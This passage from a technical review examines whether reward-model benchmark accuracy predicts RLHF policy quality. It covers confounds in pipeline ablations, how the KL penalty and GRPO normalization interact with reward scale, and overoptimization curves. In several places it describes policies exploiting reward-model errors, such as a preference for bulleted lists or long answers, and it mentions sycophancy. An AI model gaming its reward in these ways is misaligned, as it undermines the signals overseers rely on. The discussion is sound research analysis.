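In the best-of-N test, each of 113 reward models chose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open supervised-fine-tuned model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of their chosen responses on seven tasks, including math, coding and factual questions. The 95% interval is 0.82 to 0.91, though it should be somewhat wider because many of these reward models share a base model or training data. Stronger models worked less well as the source of responses because too many of their 16 responses were right, so the choice among them revealed little about the reward model.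 The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a policy whose responses vary a good deal in quality.

The team ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model each time. That model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before PPO. A DPO version, trained on the preference data that most of these reward models used, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
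|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, policy prompts like the training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor (flipped labels) | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

In the first row, PPO results level off as benchmark scores rise. Benchmark scores differ by 19 points and PPO results by 1.2, and the best PPO result came from a reward model with a benchmark score of only 55.6. Ivison and colleagues had found much the same a year earlier. In the third row, the reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, produced a policy that scored 54.5. One of the deliberately poor reward models, which did worse than guessing, produced a policy that scored 54.2.

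The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three deliberately poor ones. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with the PPE, original RewardBench and RM-Bench benchmarks.

Each PPO result is from the best intermediate checkpoint across several hyperparameter settings. It therefore measures what a team could get out of a reward model after tuning, rather than the reward model's effect at fixed settings. Picking the best checkpoint also hides any later decline from overoptimization. If only some of the nine good reward models would have led to a decline, reporting the best checkpoint would make the nine look more alike than they are.

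### A mismatch, or a worse base for reward models?

Malik and colleagues blame the low results on a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. They think the two should share the same lineage, and that the reward model's training prompts should resemble the policy's prompts. They advise teams to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the finished checkpoint.

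Three of the reward models allow a fairly clean comparison because they had the same training data, learning rate and number of epochs. The policy trained with the one that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 60.4, while the policies trained with the two that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 54.5 and 55.8. Changing the reward model's base lowered the policy's score by about five points, several times the spread among the nine good reward models, even though both bases descend from Llama 3.1 8B.

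But every policy in the experiment started from the same Tulu model. A test of mismatch needs two policies:

| | Reward model from Tulu | Reward model from Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu policy | 60.4 | 54.5 and 55.8 |
| Llama Instruct policy | not run | not run |

If Llama Instruct is a bad starting point for a reward model in PPO, the second column would be lower in both rows. If mismatch is the cause, the order should reverse in the bottom row. Both explanations predict the same top row, so top-row results alone can't distinguish them, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

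In the best-of-16 results, the three Llama-based reward models did better at choosing among the Tulu model's own responses than any of the other 14. They could evidently judge what the policy wrote before training, so the problem probably starts during training, when the policy's responses change. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap. The team also found that reward models rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do, but it didn't test whether this preference affects PPO.

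The evidence on prompts is weaker. A reward model trained only on the Skywork preference data gave 58.5, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for two trained only on Tulu's data with the same base and settings. The Skywork data differs from Tulu's in its responses and labels as well as its prompts, and it has less than a third as many pairs.

### Restricted range

Part of the disagreement between studies is statistical. A correlation depends on how much the reward models in the sample differ, as well as on how closely test score and outcome are related. If the relationship is a straight line with constant scatter, and a narrower sample has only a fraction $u$ of the original spread in test scores, the correlation falls from $r$ to

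$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

In the RewardBench 2 experiment, benchmark score and PPO result have a correlation of 0.88 across the 12 reward models in the first two rows. The benchmark scores of the nine good models are only 31% as spread out as those of all 12. The range-restriction formula predicts that this narrower spread alone would lower the correlation to about 0.50.

The actual figure is −0.26, so restricted range may not be the whole explanation. The slope is a better guide because narrowing the range of test scores doesn't bias it. Across the 12 reward models, each extra benchmark point is associated with about 0.3 more points after PPO. At that rate, the 19-point range among the nine good ones should have produced a difference of more than five points, but the observed difference was 1.2, so the curve does flatten. The cause is less clear. The DPO version reached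 about the same level without a separate reward model, so the limit may lie in the preference data or in the policy.

Restricted range also helps to explain the surprising negative correlation that Frick and colleagues found between the original RewardBench and Arena scores. They had picked their nine reward models partly for doing well on RewardBench. When all the candidates do well on a test, their scores differ little, and noise or tuning to the test can outweigh real differences in quality.

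### Changing accuracy on purpose

Public reward models come with whatever accuracy they happen to have. Three studies produced differences in accuracy deliberately.

Wen and colleagues did so by flipping labels, as described earlier, and used the same base model for all ten reward models, which avoids most of the differences between public models. Accuracy again correlated more strongly with best-of-N results (0.75) than with results under PPO without a KL penalty (0.64). These correlations are based on 90 pairings of a reward model with a gold reward, but the pairings involve only ten reward models and ten policies per method, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent cases.

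The gap between best-of-N and PPO was larger within a single subject. On math prompts, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results but only 0.15 with PPO results. This may be because PPO trains on all subjects together, so what the policy learns from one can affect its results in another. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the test compared top-ranked responses with middling ones, probably because a policy trained by PPO soon stops writing bad ones.

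The paper also asks what accuracy ought to imply if a reward model is simply the gold reward plus independent noise. With normal distributions of variance $\sigma_G^2$ for the gold reward and $\sigma^2$ for the noise, the part of a response's above-average score that reflects real quality is, on average,

$$d = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\Big(\pi\big(\mathrm{acc}-\tfrac12\big)\Big)$$

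Wen and colleagues solved numerically for the link with accuracy, which the sine formula gives exactly. About a fifth of a gain in score is real at 65% accuracy, half at 75%, and about nine tenths at 90%. If errors were random noise, then, a few points of accuracy would matter a lot, and raising the score would always raise gold reward somewhat. In the experiments, gold reward hardly fell with some pairings and clearly fell with others of similar accuracy. Independent noise of this kind can't cause a fall, which requires errors concentrated among the highest-scoring responses. Average accuracy doesn't measure where the errors are.

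Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models with PPO to answer factual questions at length. The reward models were checkpoints from different points in training, with accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three criteria and with three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a checkpoint of intermediate accuracy.

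Three other reward models rated the finished policies, but their own accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, no more than about a percentage point above the best reward models used in training. When they score one policy above another, they may well be wrong. The listed settings also include a single random seed, and the best of many noisy results will often fall in the middle of the accuracy range. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reward models that produced better policies gave more varied rewards, but on factuality the best policy's reward model gave less varied ones. The paper shows that the most accurate checkpoint needn't produce the best policy, but it doesn't establish that accuracy does harm.

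In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) varied the initial policy as well as the reward model. They made ten initial policies from LLaMA2-7B, nine fine-tuned on between 50 and 10,000 examples and one not fine-tuned, and ten reward models, nine trained on between 50 and 100,000 preference pairs and one with an untrained output layer. They ran PPO for 200 steps on each pairing, using the same Stack Exchange prompts, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Better reward models and better initial policies both led to better results up to a point, after which improving either one further did not help.

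This is the kind of crossed design that RewardBench 2 lacks, but according to the appendix, each reward model started from one of the fine-tuned policies, apparently the one of the same rank. If so, the best reward model had both the most preference data and the best starting point. Each reward model would also share a checkpoint with the policy of equal rank, and any benefit from sharing it would appear only in those pairings.

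To explain the plateau, Lu and colleagues had people compare how two of the policies responded to 1,000 prompts. The best reward model agreed with these people's judgments only about 60% of the time, and larger versions of LLaMA2, up to 70 billion parameters, did no better. But the responses seem to have been only somewhat harder to judge than ordinary test pairs, on which the 7-billion-parameter version was apparently just 66% accurate (two column labels in the paper's table appear to be swapped).

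In a further experiment, the team removed the 20% of policy prompts on which it expected the reward model to misjudge the policy's responses. Results improved even among the best pairings, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. The plateau therefore depended partly on the prompts, and a team could raise it without changing the reward model.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

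If accuracy no longer distinguishes between good reward models, another measure might still do so. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and used two of them to train the same Qwen3-8B policy.

| | Qwen3-14B as judge | RRM-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
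| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right verdicts with wrong reasons, same three tests | 40.0%, 20.1%, 36.9% | 59.0%, 36.7%, 62.4% |
| Policy during training | kept improving | collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, so the reward curve did not reveal the problem. Lai and colleagues think that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for superficial reasons, such as a preference for bulleted lists, and that the policy learned to exploit them.

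Two runs can't confirm that explanation. RRM-32B is also more than twice as large as Qwen3-14B and was trained specifically as a reward model, while Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy. The shared family alone could have favored Qwen3-14B, by the reasoning in RewardBench 2.

The paper contains a better-controlled comparison of two reward models trained from Qwen3-8B on the same data. One earned its reward for a correct verdict, and the other only if its reasons were also right. Their accuracies on the three tests differ by less than one point, but the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons on HelpSteer3 was 44.6% for the first model and 34.6% for the second. The paper reports that reward models trained in the second way led to consistently better policies, and that agreement on reasons predicts RLHF results better than accuracy on labels does. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference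 reasons and checked the reward models' reasons against them, so "right reasons" means reasons that Gemini-3-Pro would give, and part of the benefit could come from learning to judge like a stronger model.

A test can also predict outcomes better because it resembles the outcome measure more closely. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good responses in which only one suits the particular user. Scores on their benchmark correlated better with best-of-N and PPO results than scores on earlier personalization benchmarks did. The outcome measure used the same kind of user-specific criteria as the benchmark, so a closer match was likely, and the result is limited evidence about other goals.

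### What exactly changed when the reward model changed?

Replacing Athene-RM-70B with Nemotron-4-340B changes the reward model's size, base model, training data and training method all at once, which makes it a compound treatment. Because the rest of the pipeline stayed the same, the PPE experiment estimates the total effect of each swap, apart from noise, but it doesn't show how much of that effect came from accuracy. For example, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model was slightly less accurate than the 7-billion one on human votes (61.0% against 62.1%) and slightly more accurate on problems with checkable answers (63% against 60%). The policy trained with the 20-billion version scored 31 Arena points lower, a gap that neither difference in accuracy seems large enough to explain.

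Nobody can set accuracy directly, as one sets β. Researchers have to change something that affects it, and that usually has other effects.

| Study | Source of the differences in accuracy | What changed along with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Choice of public reward model | Size, base, data, training method |
| Malik and colleagues | Training data, base, learning rate, epochs | These factors, in various combinations |
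| Wen and colleagues | Share of flipped labels | Size of score gaps, since noisier labels teach smaller ones |
| Chen and colleagues | Number of training steps | Size of score gaps, degree of overfitting |
| Lu and colleagues | Number of preference pairs | Apparently the starting checkpoint |

Label flipping comes closest to changing accuracy alone, but the errors it creates are random. Real reward models have systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers, and a policy can learn to exploit these much more easily than random ones. This may be one reason accuracy seems to predict policy quality better in Wen and colleagues' experiment than in the PPO runs with good reward models.

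### Where the results agree

Some of the conflict disappears when we sort the studies by the range of reward models they tested and the method that used those models. Accuracy matters when the range includes very bad reward models. Malik and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both found that better reward models gave better policies at the low end, with a plateau higher up. A low benchmark score is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, but a lead of a few points among good ones is weak evidence that PPO will produce a better policy.

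Malik et al. and Wen et al. both found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results. One would expect this, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores.

The negative findings are weaker than their headlines suggest, and they don't show that making a given reward model more accurate, with everything else unchanged, leads to a worse policy. The negative correlations come from small sets of reward models that had already done well on a benchmark, and the accuracy paradox relies on judges that were hardly better than the reward models under test.

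The choice among good reward models can still greatly affect the policy. Policies trained with the Llama-based reward models in RewardBench 2 scored about five points lower, and training with RRM-32B led to a collapse. The benchmark scores did not predict either result, and in both cases the better reward model was more closely related to the policy. Lineage is therefore a plausible cause, but only an experiment with policies from more than one lineage can test it.

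## What have ablations of the whole pipeline found, and what do they leave confounded?

If a better reward model often does little to improve the policy, other parts of the pipeline may matter more. Researchers test this with ablations, in which they change or remove one component of a system and measure the effect. Ivison and colleagues ablated all four components they had identified and ranked preference data as the most important, followed by the learning algorithm, the reward model, and the policy prompts.

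### Four steps from one model

The main experiments all started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2 and trained with supervised fine-tuning. The outcome measure was the average score across six benchmark categories (factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following). The starting model scored 56.8.

| Step | What the team varied | What it held fixed | Effect on the average |
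|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 preference datasets | DPO | Scores from 51.5 to 61.0 |
| 2 | DPO or PPO, on five of the datasets | Base model and preference data | PPO ahead by 0.1 to 1.2 |
| 3 | Four reward models | PPO, UltraFeedback prompts | Scores from 61.6 to 62.8 |
| 4 | Two sets of policy prompts | PPO, with each of the four reward models | Mixed prompts slightly lower |

The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in a version with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. The worst was the 2024 Chatbot Arena data. Training on it lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, though the policy averaged slightly higher than the starting model on the other five categories. None of the datasets improved factuality much.

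PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average, but the differences in individual categories were larger and partly cancelled out. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. It was also 2.3 points better on safety, but that lead comes entirely from the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety scores were on average 0.2 points lower. A team that cares mostly about truthfulness could reasonably prefer DPO.

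For the third step, the team trained reward models of two sizes, either on UltraFeedback alone or on UltraFeedback mixed with five other datasets.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K (math) after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
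| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The best-of-16 column covers fewer benchmarks, so it isn't comparable with the last column. Training the 13B reward model on the mixture raised its RewardBench score by 18.8 points, but the policy's average fell by 0.6. This may be partly because the reward model improved where the policy had little left to gain. Its score on RewardBench's safety questions rose from 52.2 to 85.9, but the policy already scored 91.8 on safety before PPO. The policy prompts came from UltraFeedback, which may also have favored the reward model trained only on that data.

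In the fourth step, adding math and coding prompts slightly lowered the average with every reward model. Prompts mattered much more when the team targeted a single test. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62% with GSM8K's training questions as policy prompts and a 70B reward model. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model, by contrast, gave worse math results with prompts outside UltraFeedback.

### Does the ranking hold?

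The measured size of an effect depends on which options an experiment compares, and how many. UltraFeedback beats the 2024 Arena data by 9.5 points, but it beats a version of itself that uses one overall rating per response by only 0.7, the same as PPO's average lead over DPO. If results were random draws from a normal distribution, 14 of them would span 3.4 standard deviations on average, and two would span 1.1. So the 14 options for preference data had a better chance of showing a wide range than the two algorithms.

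There is a bigger problem with ranking preference data above the reward model. In PPO the labels reach the policy only through the reward model. When the team ran PPO on five datasets, it trained a different reward model on each, and the policies scored as follows:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
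| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Replacing the reward model trained on Arena data with the one trained on UltraFeedback goes with a gain of 6.3 points, about ten times the gain from a 70B reward model. In the ranking, those 6.3 points count as an effect of data. For a team that uses PPO, they could equally count as an effect of the reward model, since a reward model's quality depends partly on its training data. The reward model's effect in the ranking covers only making the model larger or adding data to a good dataset.

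But the 6.3 points can't be attributed entirely to the reward model either. Each PPO run also took its policy prompts from its own dataset, so the reward model and the prompts changed together. DPO, which has no separate reward model, ranked the datasets in the same order and with the same 6.3-point range. This agreement suggests that the choice of dataset in the first step would have been the same under PPO.

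The ranking also depends on the base model. Ivison and colleagues repeated their final recipe on Llama 3 8B:

| Change | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO to PPO | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Small reward model to 70B | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| UltraFeedback prompts to mixed prompts | −0.4 | −6.9 |

Policy prompts rank last, but here they had by far the largest effect of the three. About half of the loss was in reasoning, which fell from 60.8 to 40.6, and truthfulness fell by 10.4 points. The large effect could come from a real interaction between the prompts and the base model, or from a run that went wrong.

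Some of the smaller effects may be noise. The appendix gives a score of 61.7 for the same setup that scored 62.2 in the main results. That gap implies a standard deviation of about 0.35 between runs, though an estimate from one pair is very rough. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a 0.6-point difference between reward models is weak evidence that one is better. PPO's lead is better supported because it appeared on all five datasets; treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 1.3 points. The differences between datasets are too large for noise of this size to explain, but it could change the order of the other three components.

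### Ablating a process that repeats

Many laboratories repeat the whole cycle with fresh comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did every week. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied three choices in each new round: whether to train the reward model on only the latest preference data or on older data as well, whether to use only the latest reward model or combine it with earlier ones, and whether to restart the policy from the supervised-fine-tuned model or continue from the previous round's policy.

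Each method ran for four rounds with small models, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided both the labels and the gold reward. One arm had four random seeds, and the rest had eight.

In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised-fine-tuned model no longer collapsed at such distances. Keeping all the old preference data worked best, but by the fourth round this arm had four times as much data as the arm using only the latest data, as well as a wider mix. Another arm sampled from all rounds but kept the total amount of data constant, and it did only slightly better than using the latest data. So most of the benefit seems to come from having more data, or from the extra training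 steps that more data brings.

Averaging the scores or weights of all the reward models so far gave little improvement over using the latest one. The choice of starting policy mattered more. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and their mean gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

The starting policy affects the outcome through several routes, and its total effect combines them. A different policy in round two generates different responses for the next comparisons, and those comparisons train a different reward model. Continuing from the previous policy also starts the next round farther from the original model. In the arm that interpolated between old and new policies, the KL penalty also changed, because it measured distance from the new starting point.

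### Runs that never finished

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports which runs failed, information that published ablation tables rarely include. Its rewards are computed by a program rather than a learned reward model, but separating the reward's effect from other causes is the same problem. A 4-billion-parameter search agent earned points for overlap with the correct answer. It also earned or lost points for its use of evidence, the cost of its searches and repeated searches. A gate made these extra terms count only to the extent that the answer was correct.

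| What the run changed | Status | Verma's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removed all extra terms | Counted as done; stopped near step 600 | Strong |
| Removed the gate | Done | Strong |
| Removed a method that keeps outputs varied | Done | Strong |
| Made the gate's weight constant | Done | Strong |
| Removed the evidence term | Ran out of memory near step 618 | Moderate |
| Removed the cost term | Paused near step 250 | Weak |
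| Removed the repetition term | Not started | Pending |

Without any extra terms, the agent collapsed and searched far more than it needed to. Verma attributes this to the agent no longer being penalized for wasted searches. That is plausible, but the run removed every extra term at once, and the run that would isolate the cost term never finished. The completed run shows only that at least one of the removed terms helps. Verma marks the link between excessive searching and the cost term as pending, which a table of finished runs would not have shown.

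### Confounds that recur

Changing one component at a time measures its effect at only one setting of the others, so it can miss interactions. Wolf and colleagues found little benefit from combining several 70-million-parameter reward models, but combining 160-million-parameter models helped much more and came close to the results from keeping all the data. A team that tested this only on the smaller models before scaling up would have rejected a method that works at the larger size.

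Choosing the best checkpoint after training is unreliable when the test is small. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two question sets when tested on about 36 questions from each, but 55.6% and 35.0% when tested on 500 from each. At 36 questions the 95% margin is about 16 points either way, so the highest score is likely to be partly luck. Which checkpoint is best also depends on the benchmark. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, longer training kept improving results on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, but lowered them on GSM8K.

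**Using a single seed.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. Verma's runs had a $\sigma$ of about 5 points, so a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per arm and a 2-point gain nearly 100. Verma withdrew an earlier claim that a compressed number format caused no loss of quality, because it rested on one seed. With the rough $\sigma$ of 0.35 from Ivison and colleagues' repeated setup, confirming a 0.6-point effect would take about six runs per arm.

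GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback's preferences and also judges AlpacaEval 2. Ivison and colleagues got their best AlpacaEval 2 results at the lowest KL coefficient they plotted, where GSM8K results dropped, and they attribute the AlpacaEval 2 result to GPT-4's role in both. Their 70B reward model trained on the mixture gave the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate, 31.6% against 26.7% for the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, but did 6.5 points worse on GSM8K. A study that used only AlpacaEval 2 would have picked the mixture reward model and missed its worse GSM8K result. Length causes a similar problem. If the reward model and the judge both prefer long answers, a policy can improve on both by writing more.

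*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1, at two sizes, on forecasting series that grow ever faster and then crash, such as simulated epidemics. Post-training made the forecasts worse, and more so at the larger size. Because the design crosses size with post-training, it can detect an interaction between them. But as Merrill and colleagues point out, the switch from base to instruct includes RLHF along with the rest of post-training, so the worse forecasts can't be attributed specifically to RLHF, let alone to a reward model.

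The intermediate scores from Ivison and colleagues show how misleading such a comparison can be:

| | Llama 2 13B base | After supervised fine-tuning | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 32.7 | 56.6 | 71.5 |
| Safety | 32.7 | 91.8 | 91.8 |

The whole 59-point gain in safety came before PPO, so comparing only the first and last columns would wrongly credit it to RLHF. Part of the gain may reflect the format of the safety prompts, which was different for base models. Supervised fine-tuning and reward optimization may also work differently inside the model. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the internal patterns associated with repetition and with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Supervised fine-tuning changed these patterns substantially, while reward optimization mostly kept them and changed how much the model used them.

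### Fixed settings and retuned settings

Another common confound is tuning the settings for one arm and reusing them for the other. Ivison and colleagues ran Llama 3 with the hyperparameters they had chosen for Llama 2, which is one reason to be cautious about the 6.9-point drop with mixed prompts. This confound is less of a concern in their comparison of PPO with DPO, because they tuned both algorithms in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. PPO's average lead was about the same on those two datasets (0.65 points) as on the other three (0.7).

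Whether to retune at all depends on the question. Let $h$ stand for adjustable settings such as the KL coefficient, and keep everything else constant. Replacing reward model $r$ with $r'$ has a fixed-settings effect and a retuned effect:

$$\Delta_h = Y(r',h)-Y(r,h), \qquad \Delta^{*} = \max_h Y(r',h)-\max_h Y(r,h)$$

The scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern Ivison and colleagues saw, in which training with the larger reward model still worked under a weaker KL penalty.

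| | β = 0.05 | β = 0.0325 |
|---|---|---|
| Small reward model | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Large reward model | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| Effect of the large one | +0.2 | +3.0 |

With each reward model at its own best setting, the retuned effect is 63.0 − 62.0 = +1.0. Comparing both models at the old one's best setting can only understate the retuned effect, and comparing them at the new one's best setting can only overstate it.

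The 0.6-point gain from the 70B reward model includes the effect of a lower β, since the team retuned β, using 0.0325 with the 70B reward models and 0.05 with the 13B ones. This makes the gain a sensible measure for a team deciding whether to pay for a larger reward model. A researcher who wants to isolate the reward model's effect would need to compare both models at the same β, preferably at several values.

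Retuned comparisons can also be biased toward the arm with more attempts, because it has more chances to get a lucky result. If four settings are equally good and runs have a standard deviation of 0.35 points, the highest of their four scores will exceed their true mean by 0.36 points on average. Both arms should therefore get the same number of attempts, and the winning settings should get fresh runs.

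Wolf and colleagues compared starting policies only at a KL coefficient of 0.0001, where continuing from the previous policy worked badly. With a stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop in each round, the policy might have overoptimized less, and continuing from it might have worked better.

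## How do the optimizer and the KL penalty change the effect of a reward model?

Ivison and colleagues lowered the KL penalty coefficient β when they moved to a larger reward model, so their 0.6-point gain reflects both. Separating the two effects requires knowing how β changes a reward model's scores.

### Reward scale and β

For a single prompt, the KL-penalized objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

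Let $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, the solution given earlier without a derivation. Taking logarithms gives $r_\phi = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy for this objective.

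Suppose the initial policy gives two responses equally often and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. At β = 1, the ideal policy gives the higher-scoring response with probability $e/(1+e) = 0.73$. Halving β to 0.5 raises this to 0.88, and so does doubling both scores at β = 1. The effects of reward scale and β therefore can't be separated by comparing ideal policies alone.

Reward models rarely have the same scale, so the same KL coefficient β can constrain the policy more with one reward model than with another. Suppose people prefer one response to another 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2 in the Bradley–Terry model. If an experimenter flips a fifth of the labels at random, the preference rate falls to 73%, and a reward model fitted to the new labels learns a gap of about 1. It still ranks the responses as well as before, but at the same β it has half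 as much influence on the policy. Comparing policies trained with the two reward models therefore mixes the effect of label noise with the effect of a stronger penalty relative to the reward.

Without a KL penalty, the scale of the reward matters much less, because Adam, the usual method for updating a network's weights, is insensitive to the scale of the loss (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). The flipped-label experiment by Wen and colleagues largely avoids reward scale as a confound because its PPO runs had no KL penalty.

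When training includes a KL penalty, the remedy for differences in reward scale is to put all reward models on one scale before training, as Razin and colleagues did. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) uses a similar transformation to combine several kinds of reward. It computes the transformation once, from the supervised-fine-tuned policy's responses, because statistics updated during training would shift as the policy changes.

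### Group normalization

GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation within each group, so doubling all the scores changes nothing. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, as is usual in GRPO, doubling the scores is therefore not equivalent to halving β, as it would be without this normalization.

But it also makes the strength of the penalty depend on the prompt. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where GRPO settles if training runs to a stable point. With very large groups, the effective penalty is β times the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. The penalty is therefore weak on prompts where the reward model barely separates the responses, and it weakens further as the policy becomes more certain. Their formula gives these results for two equally likely responses:

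| β | Gap between scores | Better response, ideal KL-penalized policy | Better response, GRPO with very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 85% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 88% | 95% |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 62% | 99.96% |

In the last row, β is the default that Vojnovic and Yun cite from a widely used software library. A gap of 0.02 points could easily be noise, yet GRPO makes the policy almost certain to choose the higher-scoring response. This is because GRPO with groups of two uses only the sign of the gap, which is the reward model's ranking. A reward model with accurate rankings and low reward variance trains the policy slowly under RLOO, but it should be at less of a disadvantage under GRPO with groups of two.

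Some implementations subtract the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing. Normalization then divides both by the same number, so doubling the scores is again equivalent to halving β. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that for pass-or-fail rewards, this placement misweights the penalty by a factor of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%.

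### Reward and the square root of KL distance

Bai and colleagues found that the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL distance. Policies of different sizes, all trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model, followed roughly parallel lines. They suggest that a small change in the policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, and the KL distance in proportion to the square of its size.

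The ideal policy makes this precise. When β is large, the policy moves only a little, and on a single prompt

$$\text{gain in score} \approx \frac{s^2}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{gain in score} \approx s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores under the initial policy, the square root of the reward variance. In the two-response example at β = 1, the exact gain is 0.231 and the approximation gives 0.236.

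The same calculation for gold reward gives

$$\text{gain in gold reward} \approx \rho\, s_G\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

with $\rho$ the correlation between score and gold reward over the initial policy's responses, and $s_G$ the standard deviation of the gold reward. The reward model's own variance has dropped out. It affects how quickly a policy moves, or how far it moves at a given β, but for small moves the gold reward gained per unit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ depends on the correlation. This fits Razin and colleagues' observation that more accurate reward models tended to reach a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance.

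The approximation fails once the policy generates responses that the initial policy rarely generated. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the check model, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the training model. This test would not detect errors that both reward models share.

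### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured the decline by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers, which gave them a gold standard they could query as often as they liked. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90% of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, with PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the policy's scores from both that model and the gold standard.

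With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - c\log d)$$

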